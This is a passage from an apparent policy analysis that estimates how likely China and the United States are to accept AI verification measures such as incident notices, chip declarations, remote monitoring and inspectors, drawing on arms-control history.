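| Four refusals, treated as independent | 0.06 | 6% |
| The same refusals, allowing for overlap | 0.33 | 25% |
| Also a discount for age and subject | 0.52 | 34% |
| Also three acceptances | 0.73 | 42% |

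With these numbers, the history would lower an initial estimate of 20% to about 15%, and one of 80% to about 75%. The final estimate therefore depends more on the initial one than on the history.

The estimate that China would accept a demand should move more if the demand resembles warhead inspection, such as letting foreigners see unreleased weights without a barrier. Suppose each past refusal is three times as likely if China would reject such access as if it would accept it, and the past acceptances are irrelevant. An estimate of 50% then falls to about 15%, even allowing for overlap between the refusals.

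The discounts are arbitrary, but treating the cases as independent would be just as arbitrary and would introduce a larger error. The calculation also excludes evidence from AI itself, such as China's reaction to chip location checks.

### Five proposals

The predictions below assume that both governments want some restraint agreement, that the United States accepts the same duties as China, and that it doesn't combine the offer with new chip controls. If any of these assumptions is wrong, China would probably refuse everything beyond incident notices. The table shows what each explanation of China's record predicts.

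| Proposal | Military weakness | Fear of rivals' inspectors | Reputation | Rivalry between ministries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Accept, since it reveals little | Accept, since nobody enters | Accept | Accept, since diplomats can run it |
| Chip declarations | Resist while behind | Accept, since China writes them | Accept if others file | Accept for civilian chips only |
| Remote monitoring of declared data centers | Accept if sensors reveal little about capability | Accept if no rival controls the equipment | Accept if refusal isolates China | Depends on the internet regulator and security services |
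| Resident inspectors | Refuse | Refuse if a rival sends them | Accept only under strong pressure | Refuse, since security services would object |
| Challenge inspection | Refuse at military sites | Refuse unless others can block a request | Accept on paper | Accept on paper if diplomats lead |

China has already agreed to incident notification, so the prediction is about its compliance. It would probably send notices when they did little harm to its interests, and stop during a crisis over Taiwan or sanctions. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a dialogue based on the two countries' regular military talks on maritime safety, with a joint review after each incident. China cancelled those talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. If China promptly reported an incident that embarrassed it, that would be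 good evidence against this prediction.

There is perhaps a 60% chance that China would declare its civilian chips. It would probably begin with national totals and the locations of large data centers. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests exchanging these locations as a first diplomatic step, and satellites can find most of the sites anyway. Serial numbers would be harder to get, because they could expose smuggled chips and the output of Chinese factories. China stopped filing its plutonium reports when the figures were becoming informative, and it might do the same with chip declarations.

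China has around a 40% chance of accepting remote monitoring, the closest to even odds. It accepted test-ban sensors that its own institutions run, and it would probably ask for the same control over AI sensors. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm amodo, describes checks that would confirm narrow claims without revealing weights or training data. These checks would address the worry about espionage only if Chinese engineers could inspect the equipment and believed the result.

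Delay alone could defeat this kind of monitoring. In Gan's example, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the later a secret restart begins, the faster it becomes dangerous. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up, but one that starts cheating after two years needs less than six. Cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months unless monitoring gets cheaper or the terms improve. If China took decades to get AI sensors working, as it has with its test-ban stations, the agreement would end before the sensors were ready.

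China is unlikely to accept resident inspectors; the chance is perhaps 10%. Three of the explanations predict refusal, and the fourth predicts acceptance only under pressure that doesn't exist. China has never hosted a rival's inspectors permanently. It might accept Chinese auditors working to a shared standard, or staff from an international body at a few companies. If American companies accepted independent auditors first, Beijing would find it harder to refuse them, because the state broadcaster CCTV has itself demanded third-party audits.

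There is perhaps a 30% chance of a treaty text with challenge inspections, but the Chinese government is much less likely to let inspectors into a suspected military data center. The kind of vote that China wanted in the test-ban talks requires a council with many members. An agreement between two countries would have no such council, so it would have to specify whether the accused country could refuse an inspection. China would probably insist on a right to refuse, so a multilateral agreement would offer more room for a real challenge procedure.

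The four explanations make the most similar predictions about incident notification, so China's acceptance of it revealed little about which is right. Their predictions differ on declarations and remote monitoring, so China's answers to concrete, equal offers on these would be more informative than its speeches or its reaction to another American call for a pause.

### Would Washington open its own laboratories?

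Predicting that China would accept an equal agreement is of little use if the United States would not. Washington would probably agree to incident notices and, with more difficulty, to chip declarations, although US companies would want to keep their plans from competitors. For measures beyond these, the US record on chemical inspections is not encouraging.

American officials would have reason to hesitate over AI inspections too. The United States accuses Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their answers, and a Chinese inspector inside an American laboratory might learn much more than a customer can. Because the United States leads in AI, it has more techniques to lose. It would probably resist resident inspectors for the same reason that China resists revealing missile locations.

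Domestic rules could prepare companies for foreign inspection. Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, independent outsiders who would see a company's internal models, logs and messages. An Illinois law will require third-party audits of frontier models from January 2028. These measures would show that a company can survive close inspection, and they would meet part of CCTV's condition, but the auditors would be Americans reporting to an American company or state, not Chinese inspectors.

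An American refusal would also leave China's willingness to accept inspectors untested. If Washington demanded access that it would not grant in return, Beijing could refuse on grounds of equality alone, and nobody would learn whether it also objected to the inspectors. China's support for a biological weapons protocol is hard to judge for much the same reason.

A small experiment would avoid some of this. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. Panda and James McKeon cite that work to argue that technical preparation is worthwhile even when an agreement seems politically unlikely. The United States and China could similarly try the same sensors at one ordinary data center in each country. People who could help plan it already know one another, because CISS, a center at Tsinghua University, has held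 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019. Neither government would have to open a secret site, and a refusal by either would be easier to interpret than most refusals in the historical record.
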